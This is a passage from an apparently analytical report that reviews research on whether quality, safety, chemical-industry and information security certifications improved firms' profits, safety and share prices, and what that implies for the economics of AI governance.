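Cost savings don't vanish in the same way, because a supplier that has learned to waste less material still saves money after its competitor learns to do the same. But competition may force both to pass the savings on in lower prices, which would give their customers most of the benefit. Either way, Corbett and colleagues find it hard to see how a company could gain a lasting competitive advantage from a standard that anyone can adopt.

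Benner and Veloso studied suppliers to the car industry and found that once a majority of companies in an industry had adopted ISO 9000, late adopters no longer gained financially. Their study, one of those that Cândido and colleagues review, covers a single sector in the years when older editions of the standard applied.

The American manufacturers show a similar pattern. Two years after certification, the 147 companies with three years of later data were about 4.5 points ahead of their matches. Another 86 companies had only two years of later data, probably because most of them were certified in 1995. The published averages imply that these 86 were only about 1 point ahead at the same stage. Corbett and colleagues did not test this difference, and some of the 86 may have left the data because they were bought or closed. Still, the difference suggests that their long-run figure of 2.6 points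 applies to early adopters, and that a company certified in 1997 could expect less.

### How much of the gain is selection

Better companies clearly do seek certificates more often. The American manufacturers were more profitable than their industries before they began. *Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry* analyzed data from 1997 to 2002 and found that cost-effective and export-oriented companies held a software development certificate more often. The certified American companies that Ferreira and colleagues studied already earned more in the two years before certification than companies with a similar ratio of book value to share price.

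Matching removes most of that head start, but not the effect of other changes that managers made at the same time. Corbett and colleagues tried to deal with this by predicting which companies would seek certification and using the prediction to estimate its effect. They abandoned the attempt because the predictions were very poor and the estimates changed a lot with small changes to the model. They also considered whether growing European demand could have helped American exporters, who were more likely to be certified, but they knew of no evidence that European purchases had grown faster than others.

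Given the size of the gains, they think that preparing for certification and other changes both probably contributed. One interpretation they offer is that some companies have a "gene for good management" that stays inactive until something like ISO 9000 switches it on. On this view, the 2.6-point gain can't be divided between the certificate and the management, because it required both.

The evidence suggests that American manufacturers that were certified early typically gained 1 to 3 percentage points in return on assets from the combination of the certificate and the changes managers made alongside it. The certificate alone may have contributed much less, and the Basque result suggests that its effect could be close to zero in some places. Later certifiers probably gained less.

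Nearly all of these companies also chose when to be certified, even if a customer was pressing them, so they could wait until they had managers who wanted to change how the company worked. A bank that sets up AI governance because a regulator or a large client insists on it may have no such managers, and the evidence from quality certification gives it little reason to expect the same profit.

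## What workplace safety certification did for injuries and profits

Safety certification is a closer parallel to AI governance than quality certification, because its purpose is to prevent harm. According to Lo and colleagues, some large buyers, including Apple, Cisco and Tata Motors, ask their suppliers for certified safety systems. But most American manufacturers were managing safety long before the OHSAS 18001 safety standard appeared in 1999, partly because the law required it, so it is less obvious what a certificate could add.

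### Three theories of what a certificate does

Suppose a paint factory spends a year preparing for OHSAS 18001. Lo and colleagues take three predictions about what happens next from earlier research.

According to *institutional theory*, organisations often adopt a practice to look respectable to customers and regulators. On this view, the factory writes its documents, wins orders from buyers who require the certificate, and otherwise makes paint as before.

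*Normal accident theory*, which Charles Perrow developed in the early 1980s, holds that accidents are inevitable in some systems. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so there is too little slack between steps to stop a failure from spreading. Extra rules may not help, because the people who wrote them could not foresee these interactions either. Lo and colleagues add the idea of role overload, in which workers with too much to do take short cuts. The factory's workers make no paint while they are doing safety checks, so a safer factory should be less productive.

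According to *high reliability theory*, an organisation can prevent accidents if its managers make safety a priority and keep close control of its processes. The same control should also prevent spoiled batches and late deliveries. Workers who trust their managers to keep them safe can concentrate on their work.

| Theory | Safety | Sales growth | Labour productivity | Return on assets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
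| Institutional theory | No change | Improves | No change | No change |
| Normal accident theory | Improves | No change | Falls | Falls |
| High reliability theory | Improves | Improves | Improves | Improves |

### Profits and sales at certified manufacturers

Lo and colleagues searched websites, annual reports and news stories for all 8,477 listed US manufacturers and found 374 with the certificate. They could use 211 of these, all certified between 1999 and 2011.

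From two years before certification to two years after, the median company's return on assets rose 1.41 percentage points more than that of its comparison group. For a manufacturer with $200 million of assets, that is worth $2.8 million a year. The gain is a little over half of what Corbett and colleagues found for quality certification over five years. Sales growth rose by about 2 points, though the median was only weakly significant. Operating income per employee, the study's measure of labour productivity, rose by about $3,100. About 59 percent of the companies gained in profitability relative to their comparison groups, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected by chance.

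These results fit high reliability theory best, but the timing suggests that the certificate also worked as a signal. As with quality certification, profits were already rising before the companies received the certificate, and so was productivity. But sales growth did not change significantly until the year after certification, when it rose by 2.6 points, and the effect then faded.

The productivity result adds less evidence than it seems to, because return on assets and operating income per employee both depend on operating income, and a company that earns more will usually improve on both. The study is also a weak test of normal accident theory, because all these companies chose to seek the certificate, and managers who expected safety to reduce output a lot would probably not have applied.

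Other studies of profit are less favourable. *OHSAS 18001 and Economic Sustainability*, by Jia, Chen and colleagues, cites one by Fan and Lo in which sales grew faster after certification but profits did not, and another that found no financial benefit.

### Whether the workplaces became safer

Lo and colleagues used violations of safety rules as their measure. During the two years before the award, about 41 percent of the companies improved relative to their comparison groups, and 22 percent got worse. The median change, rounded to two decimal places, was zero.

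Most of these companies had little room to improve. Two years before certification, they averaged 0.089 violations per 10,000 employees, compared with 0.641 in their industries. At that rate, a company with 10,000 workers would have one violation every eleven years.

The low starting point also makes the average improvement hard to interpret. By the year of certification, violations had fallen by an average of 0.21 per 10,000 employees relative to the comparison groups, but a company that starts at 0.089 can't reduce its rate by more than 0.089. If the published averages cover roughly the same companies, more than half of the apparent improvement must have come from rising violations at the comparison companies. Certification may have protected companies from a general decline in safety, but a problem with the comparison could produce the same figure.

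The comparison companies had similar profits to the certified ones, but Lo and colleagues did not match them on safety because they lacked the resources to collect safety records for every listed company. They found no significant difference between the two groups' violation rates at the start. That is reassuring, but violations are so rare that this check could easily have missed a real difference.

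Violations are also an imperfect measure of injuries. A violation is recorded only if an inspector visits and finds it, so a factory with a clean record may be safe or may not have been inspected for years. The study gives a missing warning sign the same weight as an unguarded blade.

Viswanathan and colleagues provide better evidence because they counted injuries and illnesses. Using data from 1995 to 2016 on certified American workplaces and matched uncertified ones, they estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 percent, and cases in which the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24 percent. They also found a selection effect, in that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones.

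A buyer who only wants a safe supplier can use the certificate, because both the selection effect and the improvement mean fewer injuries at certified companies. A company deciding whether to become certified should count only the 20 percent improvement.

Injury counts also have a weakness because they depend on what workplaces record. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, gives an example. In the late 1980s, the regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. The true fall in injuries after certification could be larger than 20 percent if certification improves record-keeping, or smaller if it makes managers reluctant to report injuries that would embarrass them at the next audit.

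Researchers disagree about whether certified safety systems improve safety. The review *Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions* cites about as many works for the view that they do as for the view that a certificate does not guarantee improvement. There is even less evidence on the newer ISO 45001. According to *The consequences of ISO 45001*, a small Korean study, more than 370,000 workplaces held that certificate by 2021, but researchers had hardly examined its effects. Viswanathan and colleagues consider their result promising for the new standard because it builds on the old one.

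### Which companies gained more

Normal accident theory better predicted where certification would help. Lo and colleagues measured complexity by spending on research and by the number of employees per dollar of assets, and found larger gains in both profit and safety at companies that were high on either measure. Their estimates imply that a company one standard deviation above the average in research spending gained about 1 extra percentage point in return on assets.

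The study measured coupling by inventory, since a factory with plenty of spare parts can keep working when a delivery fails. Profits rose more at companies whose inventories fluctuated more, and safety improved more at companies with small inventories. So the companies most exposed to accidents in Perrow's theory benefited most from tighter control. Together, all these characteristics explained less than a tenth of the differences in profit gains, so they give a manager only a rough idea of what to expect.

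Research from Spain suggests a limit to this. *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001 and business performance* (Lafuente and Abad, 2018) combined a certifier's records with an insurer's accident data for 149 companies in manufacturing, construction and professional services. Companies with systematic, written processes benefited more. The effects were weaker where workers relied on unwritten knowledge and each project was different, as on a building site. Together, the two studies suggest that a safety system helps most when the work is dangerous or complicated but regular enough to describe in written procedures.

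Lafuente and Abad also assume that companies adopt the standard in response to a poor safety record, whereas the certified American workplaces were already safer than average. If companies seek certification after an unusually bad year, part of any later improvement is just a return to normal.

The evidence on when firms should adopt is conflicting. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption timing of OHSAS 18001 and firm performance*, studied listed Chinese manufacturers and found that early adopters gained financially from the second to the fourth year after adoption, while late adopters gained only in the year they were preparing to adopt. In their earlier manuscript, which covers 356 companies, Jia and colleagues reason that early adopters want the internal improvements, while late adopters respond to pressure and may follow the standard only on paper.

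In Lo and colleagues' regression on American data, by contrast, each year's delay in certification went with about 0.6 points more profitability, after accounting for size, industry and other characteristics. This may be because the certificate was still rare among American manufacturers in 2011, so even the last companies in the sample to certify were fairly early. Lo and colleagues expect the sales benefit to fade as more companies become certified. They think the safety benefit could grow, because companies with poor safety records would then have to join and would have more to improve.

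Some benefits might not appear in profits for years. *Does Employee Care Trigger Innovation Under a Healthy and Safe Working Environment?* examined 308 listed Chinese pharmaceutical companies from 2010 to 2017 and found that those with a safety certificate innovated more, as measured by patent data. This could easily be a selection effect, since a company with money to spare can pay for both research and certification.

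### Inspections that companies did not choose

From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which avoided much of the selection problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the selected companies with 409 similar ones, all with a single site and at least ten employees.

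Injuries fell by 9.4 percent after an inspection, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 18 percent. The cost of injuries fell by 26 percent, with an interval of 8 to 51 percent. Both figures come from claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for medical care and part of lost wages. An inspector who demands better injury logs doesn't change a worker's reasons for filing a claim, so changes in record-keeping don't distort these figures.

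The US Department of Labor rated the experiment's causal evidence "moderate" because the researchers did not know the full list from which the regulator had drawn the names. They had to find matching companies themselves, so the comparison group was not random. A later study by the same team, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), supports the result. It used a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random and found 9 percent fewer serious injuries over the following five years. That programme concentrated on workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*.

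The figures of 20 percent for certification and 9 percent for inspection don't show that certification works twice as well. The workplaces differ, an inspection is a single visit while a certificate involves years of work, and the 20 percent may still include some selection effect.

The study found no evidence that the inspections hurt the companies' business. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected companies had closed, against 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Sales were 0.2 percent higher at inspected companies, but the confidence interval runs from 8.4 percent lower to 8.8 percent higher, so the study cannot rule out a noticeable drop in sales.

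Levine estimates what an inspection saved. Workers' compensation costs averaged $25,253 a year at these companies, so a 26 percent reduction is worth about $6,600 a year, or $33,000 over five years. Employers also lose money when production stops or a replacement needs training. In a survey by the insurer Liberty Mutual, just over half of executives put these indirect costs at $2 to $5 for every dollar of direct costs. If those executives are right, an inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000.

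It is unclear why the companies had not made these improvements before an inspector arrived. Their managers may have overlooked cheap precautions, as high reliability theory would suggest. Or the precautions may have cost nearly as much as they saved. The average payroll was about $2.3 million, so a cost of $30,000 a year would be little more than 1 percent of payroll, too small to detect given the uncertainty about sales. The executives may also have overestimated the indirect costs. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right, but it shows that companies could have prevented more injuries without obvious harm to their business.

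### Accidents and pollution under Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried to improve safety without inspectors or outside auditors. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that all members had to adopt. Members assessed their own progress, and the association offered help to companies that were slow to adopt the practices but expelled none.

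King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those of similar-sized plants in the same line of business. Companies with higher emissions were more likely to join. In the main comparisons, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant when they compared each company only with its own earlier record. They are therefore more confident that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it caused harm.

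They conclude that polluters could gain a good reputation just by joining, because outsiders couldn't tell which members followed the practices. The same could happen with any unaudited safety promise, including one about AI.

But the programme seems to have prevented accidents, even in the years before outside audits. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Participating plants had more such accidents, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12 at other plants. To separate the programme's effect from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, the researchers needed a factor that encouraged joining but had no direct effect on accidents, and they used the share of a company's toxic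 emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. The law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so a company with a large share could meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost.

With this method, they estimate that participation reduced accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69 percent. When they instead matched participating plants with similar ones, the reduction was only 0.66. Because the two estimates differ so much, and the larger is significant only at the 10 percent level, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. They found no significant effect on fatal accidents alone.

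Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain in their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, why the same programme could work for accidents and fail for pollution. An accident wrecks the company's own equipment and raises its liability and insurance costs, and managers can prevent many accidents just by paying closer attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment. The company also saved little by emitting less, because the law did not restrict several of the pollutants. Even with the smaller estimate, they calculate savings of $180 million a year from avoided property damage, or roughly $170,000 per participating plant.

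Outside certification became compulsory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that it had no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. It may have had more effect on pollution. In preliminary results, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that participating plants' emissions fell relative to those of other chemical plants after certification began, though the rate at which they were falling did not change significantly.

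This pattern would make sense if auditors mainly make companies do things that aren't already profitable. The evidence for that is thin, because serious accidents are so rare that a modest effect could go unnoticed, and the pollution results are preliminary. In its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026*, the American Chemistry Council reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 26 percent fall in members' employee injury rate since 2017. These industry figures don't help much, because they come without a comparison with other companies.

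### How much of the cost of an injury the employer pays

The evidence that safety spending pays off for a company is fairly good when the spending protects its own workers and equipment. Certified workplaces had fewer injuries, certified manufacturers earned somewhat more, and chemical companies reduced accidents even when nobody checked on them. But the injury and profit figures come from different samples, so no one has shown that the companies that prevented the most injuries also gained the most profit.

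Employers also pay for only part of the harm. Levine estimates that an inspection in California saved society about $230,000 over five years in medical costs, lost production and lost earnings. The $98,000 to $197,000 that went to employers and their insurers suggests that they received about 43 to 86 percent of this benefit. These shares are very rough because the estimates come from different methods, and they would be lower if the total included the workers' pain. The employer's own share also depends on how much its insurer lowers the premium after a safer year.

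Even so, workplace safety is a relatively favourable case for safety spending, because an injured worker can claim compensation from a known employer, which also loses their labour immediately. Harm to a chemical plant's neighbours often doesn't cost the company money in these ways. Responsible Care did little for those neighbours before outside audits began, and may have done little afterwards.

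## What information security certification did for share prices

Information security certificates are the closest comparison with AI governance among the older certificates. Customers can't tell whether an online shop has a security flaw until somebody breaks in, and companies that buy AI software have the same difficulty judging its quality. DQS, a certification company, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as extending the discipline of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI risks.

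In both fields, threats change quickly and losses can be rare but very large. Deane, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) report in *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* that data breaches rose by 62 percent from 2012 to 2013, and that the 2013 breaches exposed more than 552 million identities. Earnings at the American retailer Target fell 46 percent in the last quarter of 2013 after a data breach. Much of the harm from a breach also falls on the people whose data is stolen.

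Information security is an imperfect comparison for AI governance because a breach usually needs an attacker, whereas a bank's AI loan screener can wrongly refuse applicants every day without one.

### Three share-price results

Deane and colleagues searched news services for American companies that announced a new ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and dropped 13 announcements that coincided with other important news. In *The stock market impact of information security investments*, Malliouris and Simpson (2019) studied the same certificate worldwide. They also studied Cyber Essentials, a simpler British scheme that covers five technical areas, such as firewalls and software updates, and requires annual renewal.

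| Certificate and study | Events | Trading days measured | Average abnormal return | Share of events with a gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 27001, Deane and colleagues | 111 announcements by US-listed companies, 2005–2015 | The day before and the day of the announcement | +0.72% | 62% |
| ISO/IEC 27001, Malliouris and Simpson | 76 certifications in more than 20 countries, 2011–2018 (74 with enough price data) | Three days before the award to two days after | −1.17% | 30% |
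| Cyber Essentials, Malliouris and Simpson | 145 awards at 62 large UK companies, 2014–2018 | Three days before the award to two days after | +1.06% | 55% |

The average company in the American sample was worth $36.6 billion, so Deane and colleagues put the average gain at $263 million. That estimate is too high, because a few very large companies raise the average value and large companies gained least. The median company was worth $6.9 billion. The smallest third of companies gained 1.25 percent, while the largest third gained 0.40 percent, a gain that could easily be chance. Banks and other financial companies gained 1.07 percent and manufacturers 1.12 percent. The published averages imply that the remaining 73 companies, 51 of them in software and computer services, gained only about 0.5 percent.

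The Cyber Essentials result is weaker than its average suggests. The median gain was only 0.20 percent, and when Malliouris and Simpson limited the influence of extreme cases, the average fell to 0.30 percent. Many of the awards went to the same companies, and some were renewals. Shares in the outsourcing company Capita, for example, rose 4.1 percent more than expected around the day a subsidiary renewed its certificate. Investors are unlikely to have thought a routine renewal was worth 4 percent of the company, so most of that rise probably had another cause.

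The fall in share prices after ISO/IEC 27001 certification doesn't depend on a few extreme cases, since the median change was −0.92 percent. The average change was also negative in all four time windows that Malliouris and Simpson tried.

### Why the results conflict

Both ISO/IEC 27001 samples are small, but chance probably doesn't explain the difference between their results. Judging by the published test statistics, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.2 to 1.3 percent for the American gain and about −2.2 to −0.2 percent for the international result.

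The timing of the certifications doesn't explain the difference either. In the American sample, the gain was 0.45 percent before 2013, which was not statistically significant, and 1.02 percent from 2013 onwards. All but one of the international certifications date from 2015 or later, so on timing alone they should have produced larger gains, not losses.

Malliouris and Simpson suggest that investors in other countries may react differently, partly because shares in some emerging markets trade less often. Only 9 of the 76 certifications they studied were at American companies, but 31 were at Australian and Japanese companies, whose shares trade in well-developed markets. When they tested for differences between countries, they found a significant one only for Nigeria, which had a single certificate.

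Share prices may also have fallen because investors expected years of further spending on the 114 controls that ISO/IEC 27001 listed at the time. Deane and colleagues cite an average certification cost of $100,000, and more for large companies. But at a company worth $1 billion, a fall of 1.17 percent is $11.7 million, or 117 times that average. For cost to explain the fall, investors must have expected follow-up costs far above the cost of certification, even though 58 of the 76 certificates belonged to subsidiaries.

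A certificate might also reveal a problem. Companies are more likely to invest in security after a breach, so investors may suspect that a newly certified company is hiding one. They may also be surprised that it hadn't taken these precautions already. In the American data, companies with a publicly known breach gained about half a percentage point less, but the difference was not significant. This doesn't test whether investors suspect a hidden breach, because public records don't include hidden breaches.

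The choice of dates may matter most. Deane and colleagues used the day the news came out, while Malliouris and Simpson used award dates from a register run by the accreditation system of Australia and New Zealand. Few investors are likely to check that register on the day a subsidiary gets its certificate, and if they weren't trading on the news, something else must have moved the price. Malliouris and Simpson also note that a fall on the award date could offset an earlier rise when the company announced its plans.

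But companies that announce their certificates aren't typical. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026), in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, examined 97 Finnish technology companies and found that the 35 certified ones differed widely in how they publicised their certificates. A company has more reason to announce its certificate if it expects customers to care. The American result is therefore a better guide to how investors react to an announcement than to what an average company gains from certification, which it probably overstates.

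The most plausible reason for a gain from Cyber Essentials is access to government contracts. The British government requires the certificate for some contracts that involve sensitive or personal information. About a third of the certificates went to companies in employment services or in aerospace and defence, which often work for the government. Malliouris and Simpson had not yet tested whether government suppliers gained more than other companies.

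Earlier studies support the idea that investors care about sales. Chai and co-authors studied 101 security investments by American companies and found larger share-price gains when the company could use the investment commercially. A later study found that share prices fell when the investment's only purpose was better security. If investors treat AI governance the same way, they will reward a company more for a certificate that wins a contract than for a test that prevents harm.

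### Profits after certification

Accounting results are more favourable. Podrecca (2023), in *ISO/IEC 27001*, compared 143 certified US-listed companies with uncertified companies of similar size and performance. From two years before certification to two years after, the median company's return on assets rose 1.55 percentage points more than that of its comparison group. That is close to the 1.41 points Lo and colleagues found for safety certification. The mean gain was higher, at 4.08 points, because a few companies did far better than the rest.

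Most of the profit gain came in the second year after certification, much later than with quality and safety certificates. Sales growth improved earlier, by a median of 4.5 points in the year before certification, with no clear further gain afterwards. Podrecca suggests that some customers demand certification when they start doing business with a supplier. A company could then win the contract while still preparing for the audit. Another possible explanation is that fast-growing companies are more likely to seek certificates, although Podrecca found no significant difference in the year before preparation began.

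The median gain probably came from better organisation, new customers or a selection effect rather than from fewer breaches. Most companies do not suffer a major breach in any given year, so preventing breaches would not raise a typical company's profit. The gain was about 0.8 points smaller for each year a company waited to be certified, which fits the earlier evidence that a certificate loses value as it becomes common.

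Smaller studies found no benefit. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (Lu, 2012) found no positive effect on financial results or share prices. Lu suggests that this is because customers see good security as an obligation and most certificates cover only part of an organisation. According to Podrecca, a 2016 conference paper with the same title by Hsu, Wang and Lu also found no relation, in a sample of fewer than 35 organisations. Samples this small could easily miss a share-price gain of 0.72 percent, the average in the American study, so these results are weak evidence against a small benefit.

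### Whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches

There seems to be no good study of whether ISO/IEC 27001 certification prevents breaches. *An Empirical Investigation of the Economic Value of Information Security Management System* (2011) found that investors reacted the same way to breaches at certified and uncertified companies, but that result doesn't show how often breaches happen.

Certifiers sometimes offer much weaker evidence, such as PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015*. By PECB's count, only 22,349 companies worldwide held the certificate in 2013, so a short list of the largest breaches could easily include none of them even if the certificate did nothing to prevent breaches.

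Organisations with Cyber Essentials certification are 92 percent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The data come from the insurer that provides the free cover included with certification. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) cites an earlier figure of 80 percent fewer claims, from a comparison of organisations with the same insurance policy.

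The second comparison is better because it rules out differences in the policy, but both comparisons could largely reflect a selection effect. The Record, a news site, reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held the certificate, or fewer than 1 percent. These few volunteers probably took security more seriously than most organisations before they were certified.

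In a case described in NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, a wealth-management company required its partner firms to get certified, and security incidents then fell by around 80 percent. Because the partners didn't volunteer, the drop is less likely to reflect unusually careful firms choosing certification. But there was no comparison group, so incidents might have fallen anyway.

An insurer could run a much better study with data it already has by matching newly certified customers with uncertified ones that had the same policy and a similar history of claims. As with injury records, the insurer would need to check whether certification changes what share of their incidents companies report.

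### How much security a company should buy

Even if a company knew that security spending prevents breaches, it would still have to decide how much to spend. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, model that decision for a company that cares only about its expected profit:

Net benefit = [v − S(z)] · L − z

Here z is the extra spending on security, v is the probability that an attack succeeds without that spending, and S(z) is the probability that it succeeds with it. L is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks. Each additional dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before. The company should therefore stop when the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar:

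−S′(z) · L = 1

S′(z) is the change in the probability of a successful attack per extra dollar spent.

Suppose a breach would cost an online shop $800,000, and there is a 50 percent chance that somebody attacks it this year. L is then $400,000. Without extra spending, every attack would succeed, so v is 1. Gordon and Loeb study two types of breach function, and a simple version of the first is:

S(z) = v / (1 + αz)

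α measures how well the spending works. With their value of 0.00001, the shop has these choices:

| Extra spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss from a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 100% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $50,000 | 67% | $267,000 | $317,000 |
| $100,000 | 50% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $200,000 | 33% | $133,000 | $333,000 |
| $300,000 | 25% | $100,000 | $400,000 |

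The shop does best by spending $100,000, a quarter of the loss it would otherwise expect. The first $100,000 saves $200,000, but the next $100,000 saves only $67,000. The shop therefore stops at $100,000, even though half of all attacks would still succeed.

For both types of breach function, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best amount to spend is always below 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss the company would expect without extra spending. The second type is S(z) = v^(αz + 1), which makes very vulnerable systems expensive to protect. With the same values of α and L, the company should spend extra only if between about 10 and 70 percent of attacks would succeed. Below that range the system is already fairly safe, and above it protection costs more than it saves. If AI models that are easy to trick are also expensive to fix, a company could maximise its profit by leaving its most vulnerable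 model without extra protection.

The 37 percent limit doesn't always hold, because it assumes that a company can get some benefit from spending a small amount. Suppose the shop first has to pay $90,000 to set up a security system that does nothing until the shop spends more. The most profitable total to spend is then $190,000, or 47.5 percent of the expected loss, which leaves the shop $10,000 better off than if it spent nothing.

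The limit also depends on how quickly the benefits of extra spending diminish. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it holds for other breach functions, but it would fail if each dollar saved about $1.25 until the risk was almost gone, because the shop would then spend about 80 percent of its expected loss. A company that dislikes risk would also spend more than the model's recommended amount. So might one that needs a certificate to win a contract, because the model includes only the losses that security prevents.

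Most importantly for AI, the limit applies only to the company's own losses. Suppose the same breach also costs the shop's customers $2.4 million, none of which the shop has to pay. Counting everyone's losses, the best amount to spend is $300,000, but the shop still prefers to spend $100,000. Making it spend $300,000 instead would leave the shop $100,000 worse off but reduce its customers' expected losses by a further $300,000.

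Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, so their limit should not guide how much a frontier developer spends to prevent its model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

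## Whether AI governance pays for companies that use AI

Researchers can rarely observe how a company governs its AI, so they rely on proxies such as what managers tell investors, which patents the company files or how a ratings agency scores it. The most informative results concern companies that did badly. Investors marked down heavy users of AI with the worst risk management, and companies lost market value when their AI failed in public. There is little evidence that a company with average governance would profit from making it excellent.

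### How investors treat badly managed companies

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, investors had to rethink what AI could do for companies and what could go wrong. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) used the release to test whether investors cared how well a company managed its risks. They sorted US-listed companies outside the technology sector by the environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores that MSCI, a ratings agency, had already given them. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, the worst-rated fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9 percent, and the best-rated fifth had +1.0 percent.

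After adjusting for size, industry and other characteristics, the worst-rated fifth still did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth. Differences among the better-rated companies were too small to distinguish from chance. About 17 percent of the companies were above the median on three AI-related measures: growth in AI staff, the share of work that AI could do, and the amount of data they held. Among these companies, those in the worst-rated fifth had an extra loss of 4.8 percentage points. Among the rest, a bad rating made no significant difference.

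Ceccarelli and Wang explain this pattern with a model in which the probability of a costly AI incident is:

p = p₀ + η · z · (1 − s)²

Here p₀ is the risk that a company faces without AI, z is how heavily it uses AI (from 0 to 1), s is the quality of its risk management (also from 0 to 1), and η is the risk that AI adds at full use with no risk management. Suppose p₀ is 1 percent, η is 8 percent and a bank uses AI as heavily as possible (z = 1). With no risk management, the probability is 9 percent a year. Raising s to 0.5 cuts it to 3 percent, and raising s to 1 cuts it to 1 percent, so the first half of the improvement removes 6 percentage points of risk and the second half only 2. The squared term is an assumption, but it fits the finding that investors penalised only the worst-rated companies.

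Two further results suggest that investors feared rare disasters rather than lower everyday profits. Options that pay out after a large fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for companies with poor social ratings, while changes in analysts' earnings forecasts did not differ between well-rated and poorly rated companies.

An ESG score is a crude measure of AI governance because it also covers matters such as pollution. But the link with AI exposure came mainly from the social part of the score, especially data privacy and security, which are at least close to AI governance. Companies with better scores before the release also had fewer cyberattacks and data breaches in 2023 and 2024, which is some evidence that well-managed companies have fewer incidents. Ceccarelli and Wang assume, but do not show, that an incident also costs such companies less.

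The badly rated companies probably suffered no lasting loss. Suppose a share pays $5 a year forever and investors want a 5 percent return, so it costs $100. If they then want 5.25 percent, the price falls to about $95. A 4.8 percent fall therefore corresponds to an extra return of roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year. In 2023 and 2024, a portfolio that bought the worst-rated AI-exposed companies and bet against the best-rated ones gained around 55 percent. That is far too much to be the reward for bearing AI risk, which is how Ceccarelli and Wang interpret it. More likely, the badly rated companies did much better than investors had expected, perhaps by luck. A manager could reasonably conclude that weak governance hurt shareholders for only two weeks.

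### What managers say and what companies patent

Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*, searched 2,452 transcripts of earnings calls in which managers of S&P 500 companies discussed results with investors between 2011 and 2021. Across 2,670 company-years, companies whose managers mentioned responsible AI on these calls at least once in a year had nearly twice as many patents the next year as otherwise similar companies in the same industry.

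Most of this gap is probably a selection effect. It fell to about 18 percent when Xiong and colleagues reweighted the sample to make the two groups more alike, and to about 15 percent when they corrected for selection with a second method. Their main analysis compares different companies within an industry, so it would show a gap if inventive companies also tended to talk more about new technology, even if the talk had no effect.

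The measure of attention is also doubtful. It picked up responsible AI in 36 percent of company-years, even though the data go back to 2011. Deng and colleagues started their literature search at 2018 because that was when most technology companies began to engage with the subject. The 480-entry keyword list may therefore be picking up broader talk about technology or ethics.

Xiong and colleagues also report that steady attention works better than occasional attention, but their numbers don't support this. They measure steadiness by the standard deviation of yearly mentions of responsible AI over several years, which is higher when attention is less steady. A company that mentioned responsible AI ten times every year would score zero, the same as one that never did. The number of mentions itself had no significant effect.

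Xiong and colleagues' most useful result may be that patent counts differed by the governance topic managers discussed. Companies whose managers talked about explaining AI decisions had more patents, while those whose managers talked about fairness had about 37 percent fewer, though the fairness result was only weakly significant. They suggest that fairness work takes engineers away from research and makes managers more cautious. If so, governance that protects loan applicants may be the least profitable kind for a bank.

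*Does AI bring value to firms?* (Wang and Yen, 2023) found that share prices were higher at companies that listed AI among the risks in their annual reports, particularly regulatory and security risks. Disclosing operational AI risks was related to share prices only at companies with better IT governance. Of these results, this is the closest to a test of governance itself, because it suggests that investors take a company's account of its risks more seriously when the company seems able to manage them. But companies with promising AI projects also have more AI risks to disclose, so the disclosure may not have raised the price.

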